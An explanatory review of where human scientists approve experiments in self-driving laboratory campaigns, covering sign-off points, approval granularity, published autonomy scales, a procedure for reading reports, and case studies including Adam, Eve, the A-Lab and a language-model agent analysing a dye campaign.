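# Where scientists approved experiments in published self-driving laboratory campaigns, and how that related to speed

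## The experimental loop and the places where a person can approve it

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots or automated instruments run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Scientists use these laboratories to search among recipes, reaction conditions or molecules that are too numerous to try one by one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a drug-discovery robot from 2015, and lists later systems that work on catalysts, proteins and inorganic materials.

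People still make many of the decisions. They usually pick the problem, and King notes that the instruments, materials, objectives and permissible actions of present systems are largely predetermined. After that, systems differ in how often a person decides anything. This also matters for AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would suggest informative experiments for people to carry out. If people are to keep making the decisions under schemes like this one, how much that slows the work depends on how often they have to decide.

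### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants a water-based gel that is as stiff as possible one hour after mixing. The gel contains a polymer, a salt and an acid, and the staff allow ten concentrations of each, which makes 1,000 possible recipes. These recipes are the candidate space, the set from which the software may choose. The staff also fix the measure of success, stiffness in kilopascals, and a budget of sixty gels. The whole series of experiments, from defining the goal to reporting the result, is a campaign.

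The software has no results to learn from yet, so it begins with twelve recipes spread widely over the space. A robot mixes them, waits an hour and presses a probe into each gel. Analysis software turns the force readings into twelve stiffness values. A statistical model fitted to those values predicts the stiffness of the other 988 recipes, and the software picks eight to make next. These eight form a round, which means the software chooses all of them before it has a result from any. Their results go into the model and the software picks eight more, repeating until the budget runs out after six rounds.

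The loop is closed because each result influences the choice of later experiments. If a robot made the same sixty gels from a fixed list, there would be no loop.

Real campaigns can be even smaller. Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues (2026), in *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab*, tuned an enzyme test with a home-built liquid handler. People set the target and the allowed concentrations of four reagents. The system then ran sixteen starting experiments and four rounds of six, forty experiments in all. Other papers divide the cycle into different numbers of steps (seven in King, four in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026)), but they describe the same cycle.

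### How the software chooses

Choosing experiments well matters most where experiments are slow. In catalyst research, testing a material is typically the slowest step, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025), so the fewer loops a laboratory has to run, the better.

Active learning means choosing the next experiments by how much they should improve the model. If the gel laboratory wanted to map how stiffness depends on the recipe, the software would pick the recipes about which the model is least certain. A laboratory that only wants one very stiff gel would use Bayesian optimisation, a form of active learning that searches for the best settings. The model predicts the stiffness of every untested recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and a formula combines the two into a score. The software picks the recipe with the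 highest score next.

One common formula is

score = prediction + λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how much the search favours the unknown. Say that after twelve gels the model predicts 5.0 kilopascals for a recipe close to the current best, with an uncertainty of 0.5. For a recipe in an untested corner it predicts 3.0, with an uncertainty of 3.0. With λ at zero the familiar recipe wins, 5.0 to 3.0. With λ at one the untested corner wins, 6.0 to 5.5. Somebody has to set λ, and although it looks like a technical detail, it steers every choice that follows.

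If the software fills a round with the eight highest-scoring gels, they may be nearly identical. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) describes one remedy, in which the software picks a recipe, treats the model's prediction for it as a real result, refits the model and picks again. All eight choices still rest on the same real data. Larger rounds leave fewer points at which new evidence, or a person, can change the search.

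### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine does a step, while autonomy means that it makes a decision. If software chooses each recipe and a student mixes it by hand, the loop has autonomy but little automation. A robot that works through a chemist's typed list is automated but has no autonomy.

Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) make much the same distinction in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*. They point out that a perfectly specified automated process leaves no room for autonomy, and that an autonomous platform can include people, who sometimes do a task more efficiently than a machine. They also argue that autonomy lowers raw throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time, but lets a platform cope with unfamiliar chemistry.

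*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign to find which oxidising agent produces the most of an orange-type dye compound from a simple starting material. People pipetted 28 small reaction mixtures onto a plate by hand, left them to react for sixteen hours and filtered each sample by hand. After all the chemistry was finished, a language-model agent chose the order in which an instrument measured the mixtures and interpreted the results.

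### The possible sign-off points

A sign-off point is a moment when work cannot continue, or a result cannot be accepted, until a person decides. The approval may be recorded or only implied by the workflow. The gel campaign could include seven kinds of sign-off point, though a laboratory need not use them all.

| Sign-off point | What a person can still change | What is already spent |
|---|---|---|
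| Goal and measure of success | Everything, including whether to make gels | Planning time |
| Candidate space | The ingredients and their ranges | Planning time |
| Method and safety limits | Mixing order, temperatures, the stiffness test | Ingredients bought, work on the robot's set-up |
| Each round | The next eight recipes | All earlier rounds |
| Each experiment | The next recipe | All earlier gels |
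| Decision to stop | Whether to make more gels | Anything up to the full budget |
| Final analysis | The claim, and whether to repeat a test | The gels and the instrument time |

**Goal and measure.** A mistake in the goal or measure is easy to fix immediately but does more damage later, because the loop will optimise a bad measure as efficiently as a good one. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, some mixtures used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than potassium permanganate did. A search that measured the starting material consumed would have favoured the wrong conditions. If several properties matter, such as stiffness and cost, somebody must also decide how to weigh them against each other.

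**Candidate space.** Approving the candidate space allows any recipe inside it to be run, so choosing the ranges takes a lot of expert judgement. For example, Maroulis and colleagues had to keep the concentration of a helper enzyme high enough that it would not limit the reaction they wanted to measure. Snapp and Brown advise operators to check whether the best results lie at the edge of a range, which suggests that the range is too narrow. A person who approves the space once and never looks again will miss this sign. In the dye campaign, the agent proposed the mixtures and chemists reviewed the design. After the plate was prepared, adding another oxidant would have required more bench work.

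**Method and safety limits.** *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, lists types of limits that people can set in advance: maximum temperatures and pressures, chemicals that must not meet, zones that a robot arm must stay out of, and the required order of steps. Software can check every proposed experiment against such limits, which can partly replace approving each experiment individually, but only for the risks that the limits cover. In the dye campaign, automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample already waiting. None of the checks assessed whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

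Approving a method may also leave some of its steps open to change. On Canty and colleagues' platform, the software may add or change steps to get around an obstacle, and the completed workflow can differ substantially from the one its designer proposed.

**Rounds and single experiments.** A person who approves a round of eight experiments can review all the recipes together and reject a bad one, but must judge the eighth without knowing the result of the first. A person who approves each experiment separately can use every earlier result if they wait for it, but the robot is then idle until they approve the next experiment.

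**The decision to stop.** Maroulis and colleagues write that campaigns usually stop when the budget has run out, the model has stopped improving, or the search has reached its target. Someone who approves a budget at the start is therefore making the decision to stop in advance. The budget may also affect how the search proceeds. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored measurements to the agent under different budgets. With tight budgets, the agent typically reached the best mixture at about the seventh measurement, but with a budget large enough for all 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best mixture at the twenty-first. They ran the large budget only once, so this is thin evidence that a generous cap can slow the search.

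In the same campaign, the researcher approved a limit of 20 measurements, then about twenty minutes later asked for every mixture to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. An approval on file therefore may not show the limits a campaign actually ran under.

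**Final analysis.** A person approving the final analysis can narrow the claim or order a repeat, but can no longer improve the original experiments. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye, and the team made an authentic sample of the compound, which gave the same instrument signature. Permanganate performed well ahead of the other oxidising systems, three of which were too close to one another to rank. Each condition had been tested in only one well.

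### How much one approval releases

Approval granularity is the amount of work a person approves in one decision. The gel laboratory's campaign of sixty experiments needs sixty decisions if the laboratory approves each one separately. It needs seven if the laboratory approves by round, one for the starting twelve gels and one for each of the six rounds of eight. It needs one if the laboratory approves the whole campaign.

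Liu and colleagues used the coarsest level of approval. A person approved the objective, measure, method, injection volume, budget and permitted samples once, and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. In the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Approving each experiment would have required someone to respond 13 times in that period.

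Coarse approval was already common by 2023, when Snapp and Brown wrote that meaningful human involvement in most published campaigns ended with the set-up, apart from restocking. They thought this was reasonable for a campaign of a few days but increasingly unrealistic for one of weeks or months. Their own campaign ran more than 25,000 experiments over two years, and they adjusted many settings during it. They recommend revisiting settings such as the range of parameters and the measure of performance, both of which a person approves at the start.

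Such adjustments are not sign-off points, because the experiments continue while people make them. A campaign can therefore have a single formal approval and a great deal of human steering. Dailing (2025), in *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, describes a borderline case. At Argonne National Laboratory, software monitors a self-driving laboratory called Polybot and, when performance declines, prompts the researchers to decide whether to switch strategy or refine the candidate space. This would be a sign-off point triggered by events if the robot had to wait for their decision, but one of the project's leaders calls the human actions optional, which suggests that it does not have to.

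### Decisions, manual steps and repairs

People also do work on these systems that involves no scientific decisions. A manual step is physical work that does not change which experiment is run, such as refilling the polymer bottle or pipetting a recipe the software has picked. A repair is unplanned work to get a stalled or faulty system running, such as clearing a blocked nozzle. Canty and colleagues' control software separates errors that need a human from those the system can recover from. Neither manual steps nor repairs count as approvals, though either can delay a robot for hours.

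The distinction between a repair and a decision is less clear when the repair leaves a choice to make. Clearing the nozzle is a repair, but choosing whether to remake or drop the three gels it spoiled is a decision that changes the data the model learns from. In the dye campaign, the agent flagged two samples as probable failed transfers, and after the last campaign measurement the researcher asked for both to go back in the queue. That request was a decision about which experiments to run, even though a fault had prompted it.

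Zhang and colleagues say evaluations should list any manual intervention that one of their framework's design requirements depends on. If a report gave only a combined total of decisions, refills and repairs, a laboratory with an unreliable pump would look closely supervised because the repairs would raise its count.

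## How to find the sign-off points in a published report

Liu and colleagues stated exactly which approvals their agent needed. Many other reports only call a system autonomous or closed-loop, or give it an autonomy level, so the reader has to work out who decided what. In North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani complains that "different research teams are defining 'autonomous' differently" and that they report different parts of their work. The safest way to read such a report is to ignore the label at first and go through the loop one point at a time.

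### The procedure

The table lists the sign-off points from the gel campaign, with rounds and single experiments combined. Two added rows cover work that may involve no scientific decision but often includes one that is easy to miss.

| Point in the campaign | Question to ask | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and measure | Who chose the quantity to improve, and did it change later? | Introduction, methods, code |
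| Candidate space | Who set the ingredients and ranges, and did anyone change them? | Methods, supplementary tables |
| Method and limits | Who set the thresholds that turn a reading into a result? | Methods, supplementary notes |
| Rounds and experiments | Did the software's choices go straight to the robot? | Methods on data transfer, logs |
| Decision to stop | Did a budget, a rule or a person end the campaign? | Results, logs |
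| Final analysis | Who checked the claim, and with what extra tests? | Results, author contributions, later corrections |
| Physical handling | Who loaded, moved, sealed and refilled? | Methods, photographs of the set-up |
| Failures | What stopped, who restarted it, and which runs did someone drop? | Supplementary notes, logs, news reports |

For each row, the reader records one of four answers: "person decided", "software decided", "person did manual work" or "not reported". For the first three, the reader also copies the sentence in the report that supports the answer. If there is no such sentence, the answer is "not reported", even if the paper's title contains the word "autonomous". Relying on the title could lead the reader to credit a robot with work that a person did, such as carrying a plate.

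Some rows need two answers because people often set a rule that the software then applies hundreds of times. The rule gets "person decided" and each application gets "software decided". If the robot waits until someone accepts the software's proposal, the answer is "person decided", however rarely that person refuses. Someone who only copies the proposal into the robot's control program is doing manual work, not making a decision. Every "person decided" also needs a note of when the decision came and how much work it allowed, because otherwise one approval before the campaign would look the same as an approval before every round.

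If people intervened often, it helps to record the interventions in more detail. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for computational materials research, sorts them into seven roles: initial specification, clarifying the science, correcting a set-up or analysis, redirecting the goal, ruling a method in or out, settling a conflict the system cannot resolve, and stopping or redirecting the work. In its case study, one explanation was withdrawn and others were downgraded to qualitative statements after an audit, and a person then signed off on the final claims.

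Some records identify sign-off points better than others. Author contributions are usually too coarse. For example, *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) credits one author with data curation, investigation, formal analysis and validation. These standard terms show that a person analysed the results, but not when. Logs are much better because they can contain decisions missing from the approval form, such as the raised measurement limit in the dye campaign. Time stamps also help, because a robot that regularly stops at midnight and resumes at nine may be waiting for someone.

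Later corrections are also worth searching for, because they can reopen a final analysis that looked finished. The 2023 paper from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned its claims.

### A worked example

In *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, Leurs, van den Hout and colleagues (2025) mapped the concentrations at which two oppositely charged polypeptides (chains of amino acids) separate from water into tiny droplets. A pipetting robot mixed the samples, a microscope photographed them, and a model chose the next eight samples to test. The main campaign covered 72 samples in nine rounds and took about four hours. The researchers estimate the same work would have taken more than a week by hand. They rate the platform Level 4, on a scale described below, and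 write that humans are "only tasked with defining the initial search space".

| Point in the campaign | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and measure | Person decided | The authors set out to map the droplet boundary |
| Candidate space | Person decided, once | 81 concentrations of each polypeptide, so 6,561 recipes |
| Method and limits | Person decided the rule, software decided each sample | At least 12 particles, spread over three of four image positions, count as droplets |
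| Rounds | Software decided, within a cut-off that a person set | Only recipes with an uncertainty of 0.60 or more qualify |
| Decision to stop | Person decided (implied) | All three repeats ended at exactly 72 samples |
| Final analysis | Person decided | The authors compared the map with light-scattering tests |
| Physical handling | Person did manual work (implied) for refills, not reported for the plate | The robot prompts for refills; no one is named as sealing or moving the plate |
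| Failures | Not reported | The methods mention no stoppages |

People therefore decided a good deal more than the search space, although nearly all of it came before the first sample. The cut-off of 0.60 is a good example. The model gives each recipe a probability p of forming droplets, and the authors measure its uncertainty as

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a prediction is zero when the predicted chance of forming droplets is 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when that chance is 50%. A cut-off of 0.60 limits the next round to recipes with a predicted chance between roughly 29% and 71%. Leurs and colleagues note that the cut-off can be chosen freely. A lower one would have let the software search further from the predicted boundary.

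The entry in the stopping row is an inference. The paper describes the cycle as repeating until the predictions converge, but every repeat ran to 72 samples, even though the predictions changed little after about 40. A fixed budget explains this better than a convergence rule.

For the handling row, the authors write that each sample "was transferred" to the imaging plate, which "was then sealed" with foil. The robot probably did the transfer, since the plate sat on its deck. But the listed equipment includes no sealing device, and the authors do not say how the plate reached the microscope. They name more robotics as a future improvement. A person probably sealed and carried the plate, but "not reported" is still the right entry.

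The platform also mapped a larger space with salt as a third variable, using 640 samples in each of two repeats. At high salt, the image analysis labelled some solid clumps as droplets because it counted any bright patch above a certain size. The researchers recognised that these were clumps. Although the software had classified every sample, a person still had to decide what the classifications meant. The candidate space is usually the best-documented row, but here the methods give the salt range as 25 to 2,050 millimolar in one place and 50 to 2,075 in another.

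### What the published scales measure

In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) propose that every report give the lab's degree of autonomy, operational lifetime, throughput, experimental precision, material usage, accessible parameter space and optimisation efficiency, which compares the software's search with a baseline such as random sampling.

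Volk and Abolhasani sort self-driving laboratories into four categories by degree of autonomy. In a piecewise system, a person takes the data to the algorithm and takes its choices back to the equipment. In a semi-closed-loop system, the algorithm and the equipment are connected directly, but a person still does at least one step, typically collecting a measurement or resetting the apparatus. A closed-loop system runs experiments, resets the apparatus, takes measurements, analyses the data and selects the next experiment without human help. A self-motivated system would also set its own scientific objectives, but they knew of none.

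These categories describe people's contact with the running system, which only partly matches their role in decisions. In a piecewise system, the person in the middle may only pass along experimental conditions or may also judge them. Volk and Abolhasani consider it an advantage that this person can filter out erroneous conditions, which involves deciding which experiments to run. Leurs and colleagues call their platform closed-loop, but this scheme would class it as semi-closed-loop if someone carried the plates by hand, even though that would not change who or what made the decisions.

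The figures for lifetime and throughput are more useful here. Volk and Abolhasani want papers to report both demonstrated and theoretical lifetime, each with and without human assistance. The demonstrated unassisted lifetime is closest to unattended time, the longest stretch a system ran without a person acting on it. One of their systems could run for a month, but only if someone prepared a fresh supply of a chemical every two days because it went bad. A report that gave only the month would leave out about fifteen visits. The same system could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but the actual rate was nearer 100 for the slower reactions in the study.

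Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) began *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* with a spring 2023 survey of what researchers wanted. It drew 102 responses, though fewer people answered each question, and the authors warn that recruiting by email and social media may have biased the results. Of 55 experimentalists who described the slowest step in their work, 64% wanted to automate it. Some of the others thought the step needed their expertise, had worse bottlenecks outside the laboratory, or doubted that a robot could do tasks people find easy, such as preparing materials.

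Far fewer respondents, 26%, were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The rest wanted to keep doing some tasks themselves, such as forming hypotheses, setting objectives, designing experiments, interpreting data and adjusting complex experiments as they ran. The authors were surprised that respondents also preferred not to automate tasks they saw as unsafe, partly because a robot sharing a room with people might fail to recognise a hazard. These answers describe where researchers want to make decisions, which may differ from where they made them in published campaigns.

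Hung and colleagues then defined six levels, from L0 (no automation) to L5 (full autonomy), based on five activities: carrying out the process, analysing data, interpreting data, making decisions, and communication between the steps. Each level requires a minimum amount of automation in all five, so the least automated activity determines the level.

Hung and colleagues' own example of L2 shows how the level label can mislead. In a study of battery charging, software analysed and interpreted the data and chose the next experiments, which would fit L3. But the steps were poorly connected. People put the cells into the test machine, started and stopped the tests, and decided when the experiment was complete, so the study stayed at L2. Hung and colleagues describe L0 to L2 as levels at which people remain responsible for interpretation and decisions, so a reader who saw only "L2" would wrongly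 conclude that people had chosen the experiments. The label also doesn't distinguish loading the cells, a manual step, from ending the experiment, a sign-off point.

Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a policy review, present a scheme from earlier work that separates hardware from software. This is the scale on which Leurs and colleagues claim Level 4. Hardware runs from 0, for manual experiments, through single automated tasks and automated workflows to 3, for a fully automated laboratory. Software depends on who sets the search space and who selects the experiments:

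| Software level | Search space | Experiment selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0, human ideation | Person | Person |
| 1, single cycle | Person | Software |
| 2, repeated closed-loop cycles | Person | Software |
| 3, generative | Software | Software |

This scale comes closest of the published ones to recording sign-off points, because two of its questions match rows of the procedure. It doesn't cover the measure of success, the decision to stop or the final analysis. Even at its top hardware level, people still do the restocking, resetting and maintenance.

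Combining the two scores into one overall level loses much of the information. Level 2 includes both laboratories where software selects experiments over many cycles and people carry them all out by hand, and laboratories where people select every experiment and robots run the whole workflow. People make decisions at opposite stages in these two kinds of laboratory, so anyone studying approvals would want to know which kind a report describes.

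The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Tobias and Wahab also give an older, one-dimensional scale, on which the mobile robot chemist, a robot that carries samples around an ordinary laboratory, is at level 3. It would be at level 4 on the two-dimensional scale because it ran repeated closed-loop cycles with an automated workflow. At the top of the older scale, level 5, a person still gives the laboratory its high-level goals, while the self-motivated system at the top of Volk and Abolhasani's scale would choose its own.

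The older scale borrows from the levels for self-driving cars. Beal and Rogers made the comparison explicit in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020), describing the investigator as the "driver" of a laboratory heading towards an intended goal. The comparison works for supervision but less well for approvals, because driving a car doesn't include choosing the destination, which is a large part of doing science.

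### Common misreadings

The word "autonomous" may apply to only one stage of a campaign. Tobias and Wahab's list of notable self-driving laboratories in chemistry includes a 2022 system that optimised a widely used carbon-coupling reaction. Machine learning modelled the yields, but people dispensed the liquid reagents, loaded the vials and did the analysis afterwards. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 review, finds that authors still often conflate automation with autonomy.

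Passive sentences are another problem because they leave out who acted. "The plate was sealed" hides at most a manual step, but "outliers were removed" or "promising candidates were selected" may hide a sign-off point. The reader can rewrite such a sentence with a subject, and enter "not reported" if the paper doesn't identify one.

Discarded runs are easy to miss because they do not appear in the results. If the gel laboratory reports 60 gels but its log lists 66, a person may have judged six faulty, or a rule may have excluded them automatically. If a person dropped them after seeing they were soft, the search would look better than it was. A reader can compare the number of experiments started with the number analysed, and look for the rule that accounts for the difference.

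Descriptions can also conflict. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), an article in *Scientific American*, describes an AI agent at the A-Lab that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, but later describes people as "deciding what to test next". The agent may choose recipes while people choose the target materials, or people may approve each proposal. People would be approving experiments at very different levels of detail in these two cases, and the article doesn't settle which is right.

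### Repairs, the work that reports leave out

A photograph caption in Sisson's article describes the A-Lab as running experiments at all hours with "no humans required". According to the text beside it, work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault. In the early days, the team also had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

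This is consistent with the A-Lab's Level 4 rating, because the scales allow for maintenance, but it changes what "running overnight" means. If a laboratory needs one five-minute repair every night for twenty nights, its assisted lifetime is twenty days and its unattended time is about one day. Someone also has to be on call for all twenty nights, which a count of scientific approvals would not include.

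Wu and colleagues write that dropped samples, misplaced equipment and incomplete set-up are common in self-driving laboratories, and that current designs often assume near-perfect automation. They staged three faults: a vial transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Volunteers, most of them novices, fixed these by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching a camera feed. In a separate demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill and tidy the glassware.

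People can make some repairs remotely, so an empty laboratory doesn't prove that the system ran unattended. If the log recorded only the robotic arm's movements, a human repair would look like automation, and the reader would have to find out who issued the commands.

How often repairs happen is unknown, because no published study appears to have counted human interventions across many campaigns. Sisson gives anecdotes, and Wu and colleagues simulated their faults. Volk and Abolhasani's review of seventeen studies comes closest, but it counted omissions. It found that 71% gave no data on the precision of their automated system and 65% did not compare their algorithm with any other. *MatHarness* does record interventions by type, but only for a single case study carried out on computers, with no physical equipment that could jam. We therefore can't tell whether the A-Lab's night-time alerts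 are typical, or whether laboratories with higher autonomy ratings need fewer repairs.

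## Approving the question and the materials: Adam and Eve

The robot scientists that Ross King's group built from 2004 onwards suit this procedure well because the group recorded fairly exactly who did what. People approved a question and a stock of materials, and the software then chose experiments without further approval. Most of the problems originated in that first approval.

### The 2004 robot and its technician

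*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes the group's first robot scientist, which consisted of a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader and three computers. Its task was to work out which yeast genes encode which enzymes in the pathway that makes three amino acids. Biologists already knew the answers, so the team could check the robot's conclusions.

Each experiment used a yeast strain that lacked one gene. Without that gene, the yeast could not make a compound it needed, and it stopped growing unless the robot added a nutrient that bypassed the missing metabolic step. The nutrients that restored growth indicated which step the strain lacked.

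According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the team supplied eight strains and nine nutrients and allowed the nutrients singly or in pairs. This made 45 combinations per strain and only 360 possible experiments, but running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or about ten days, would settle the question for most of the genes, so before the robot started, the team set five rounds as the maximum.

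Within those limits, the software chose each experiment by estimating the cost of getting down to a single explanation:

expected total cost = cost of this experiment + average cost of another experiment × number still needed

Cost mattered because the most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. If eight explanations were equally likely and other experiments cost £10 on average, a £10 experiment that divided the eight into two groups of four would leave about two more experiments to do, for an expected total of £30. A £5 experiment that could only separate one explanation from the other seven would leave about 2.6 more on average, for a total of about £31. The software would therefore pick the £10 experiment over the £5 one that a rule of always buying the cheapest would choose.

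The software prompted a technician to move the trays of yeast in and out of the incubators and to do several other steps. King, Young and colleagues stress that nobody contributed intellectually to designing the experiments or interpreting the data. The technician's work was therefore a manual step, though the campaign would have stopped without it.

The software needed less time and money than either random choice or the cheapest-first rule, and King, Young and colleagues report that it chose experiments as well as the best humans they tested. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, identify these people as graduate students in computer science and biology, and describe the costs and numbers of experiments as comparable. A news report in *Scientific American* was slightly more favourable to the robot, crediting it with fewer experiments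 and lower costs. The comparison measured how well people and software choose experiments, not how much faster a laboratory works when nobody has to approve them.

For five of the eight genes, the campaign ended with two to four possible enzymes instead of one, because the nutrients needed to tell them apart were not in stock. The 360 candidate experiments the team had approved did not include the ones that could have settled the answer, so no method of choosing among them would have identified a single enzyme for these genes.

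### Adam was a different machine

Adam, which the group commissioned at the end of 2005, had robot arms to move the plates. Reviews sometimes confuse it with the 2004 robot. Sverchkov and Craven, for example, describe Adam's search for unknown genes as a study of the amino-acid pathway from the 2004 work, and present the 2004 robot's comparison with graduate students as a test of Adam. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* dates Adam's closed-loop design to 2004, before the machine existed.

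The confusion probably arose partly because Adam later repeated the 2004 task, with slightly better results. The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 paper on Adam presents this repeat as the demonstration that a robot scientist could run cycles of experiments automatically. The new findings came from a separate study on the same machine.

| | 2004 robot | Adam's 2009 study of unknown genes |
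|---|---|---|
| Question | Known gene functions in one pathway | Unknown genes for 13 enzymes |
| Model of yeast | About 10 reactions | About 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites |
| Who moved the plates | A technician, when the software asked | Robot arms |
| Growth measurements per day | About 200 | More than 200,000 at full capacity |
| Comparison with people | Choice of experiments | None |

A reader who merges the two columns would wrongly conclude that Adam matched human scientists at choosing experiments, or that the 2004 robot worked without a technician.

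### Adam, from the model to the conclusions

King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) write in *The Automation of Science* that Adam's hardware needed a technician only to add supplies and remove waste. They also call the hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run for a few days without human intervention, but they advise keeping a technician nearby.

People chose the question. Biologists believe that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but they do not know which genes encode some of the enzymes those reactions need. The group called them orphan enzymes and set out to find their genes.

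People also built the model that defined the search. It represented yeast metabolism as a network of reactions and predicted that a cell would grow if a path led from its nutrients to every compound it needed. The team took most of the gene information from a version of KEGG, a public database, that they froze in October 2006. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) add in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that the team corrected the model by hand wherever they noticed conflicts before letting the software generate hypotheses. This is the campaign's clearest sign-off point, although the workflow only implies it.

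The software then formed the hypotheses. For example, one orphan enzyme helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. The database held a single gene for this type of enzyme, from the rat. A search for similar sequences in yeast found three genes, which gave three hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the software looked in the model for metabolites within two reactions of the enzyme and kept those the laboratory had in stock.

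Next, the software designed plates to compare four conditions: yeast without the gene and normal yeast, each with and without an added metabolite. If the hypothesis was right, the metabolite would change the growth of the two kinds of yeast by different amounts. Each condition filled 24 of a plate's 96 wells, arranged so that differences between parts of the plate would not be mistaken for a result. The *Supporting Online Material* calls such designs impractical to do by hand.

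Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each typically ran for four days. The campaign produced 26,495 growth curves. For each hypothesis, software tested whether it could tell the two kinds of yeast apart by their response to the metabolite, and estimated how often chance alone would do as well. A result counted as significant if that probability was below 5%, and the researchers checked the software's results with conventional statistics.

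Adam's software formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Twelve had no previous evidence and passed the test. Six more had strong support in earlier literature, although the growth evidence for one was weak. One failed the test, and one passed but is probably wrong.

People did the direct checks by purifying the proteins from the three genes that the software had proposed for the lysine enzyme. All three had the predicted activity. These tests covered only two of the twelve new conclusions, not three as Sparkes and colleagues count, because the table in *The Automation of Science* lists one of the three genes among the six that the literature already supported. The evidence for the other ten comes from growth experiments and the team's reading of the literature.

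That reading required judgement, because many of the genes already had a known function and the team had to decide whether it ruled out the new one. They counted a known function against a hypothesis only if it could explain the growth results by itself. Two genes, for instance, already had a different enzyme function on record, but the team let the new hypotheses stand because the earlier tests might not have been able to distinguish the two functions.

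The six hypotheses with earlier support were included by accident. The database was incomplete, so the software treated their enzymes as orphans when they were not. The paper uses these hypotheses as a positive control, since the software reached the known answers without having them. This is reasonable, but more than a quarter of the campaign's hypotheses were still about questions that biologists had already answered. A literature search before the experiments would have shown this.

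Aberystwyth's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, an index to the campaign's data, lists the automated and manual studies separately. Its contributions list credits "automated experimentation" to Adam and the manual experiments to four named people. Short summaries lose this distinction. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a paper on AI systems that do research, describes the robot scientist as "independently identifying functional genes in yeast metabolism". "Independently" is fair for the choice of experiments, but people supplied the question and the model and decided which conclusions to accept.

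### The doubtful conclusion about YIL033C

The hypothesis that is probably wrong was the software's prediction that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 metabolites that should have affected yeast without a glutaminase gene did affect the strain without YIL033C. This was statistically one of the strongest of the 20 results.

But biologists already knew that YIL033C encodes part of a protein kinase, a molecule that switches other enzymes on and off. Damage to this kinase can disturb growth in many ways, so this function alone may explain all 11 results. Adam's model contained metabolic reactions but no control mechanisms, so the software could not represent this explanation. The gene may still have both functions. Glutaminase releases ammonia, and the authors find it intriguing that yeast with a faulty copy of the gene is sensitive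 to a shortage of ammonium.

A person approving each experiment would probably not have caught the problem. The plates were well designed and the growth data were clear, so anyone checking the results as they came in would have seen one successful prediction after another. Repeating the experiments would only have made the conclusion look stronger.

The team had a better chance to notice the missing kinases when it approved the model, but it was looking for conflicts between pieces of information, not for gaps. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to ask what kinds of gene the model left out.

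The best time for a sign-off was before Adam tested any of the 20 hypotheses, but the campaign had no review at that point. A biologist who looked up YIL033C would have found the kinase and could have asked for a control, such as adding nutrients unrelated to glutaminase. If those had also changed the strain's growth, the kinase would have become the more likely explanation. The list was short, and the team did look up every gene, but only during the final analysis. By then they could mark the conclusion as doubtful, but they needed further experiments to settle it.

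### Eve in 2015

Eve searched for drugs against tropical diseases. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) write that "the extent of human intellectual effort" was defining the problem, engineering the biological tests and setting up the learning problem, which was to predict a compound's activity from its structure. People also maintained Eve, its supplies and the yeast stocks, and started certain programs by hand between stages because the software was not fully integrated.

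By approving a test, people set the criterion for a promising drug that would apply to every compound Eve screened. The team replaced a yeast gene with the equivalent gene from a malaria parasite in one strain, and with the human version in another. A useful compound would slow the growth of the strain with the parasite gene but not the strain with the human gene. Each test took about one person-month to build and cost about $15,000.

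The authors say that a person started the programs manually, but that these steps were predetermined and could have been automated. This suggests that the person had nothing to decide, although Eve still could not continue until someone came. A log of the pauses would look the same as one from a laboratory where a scientist approved each stage, so only the authors' statement distinguishes the two cases.

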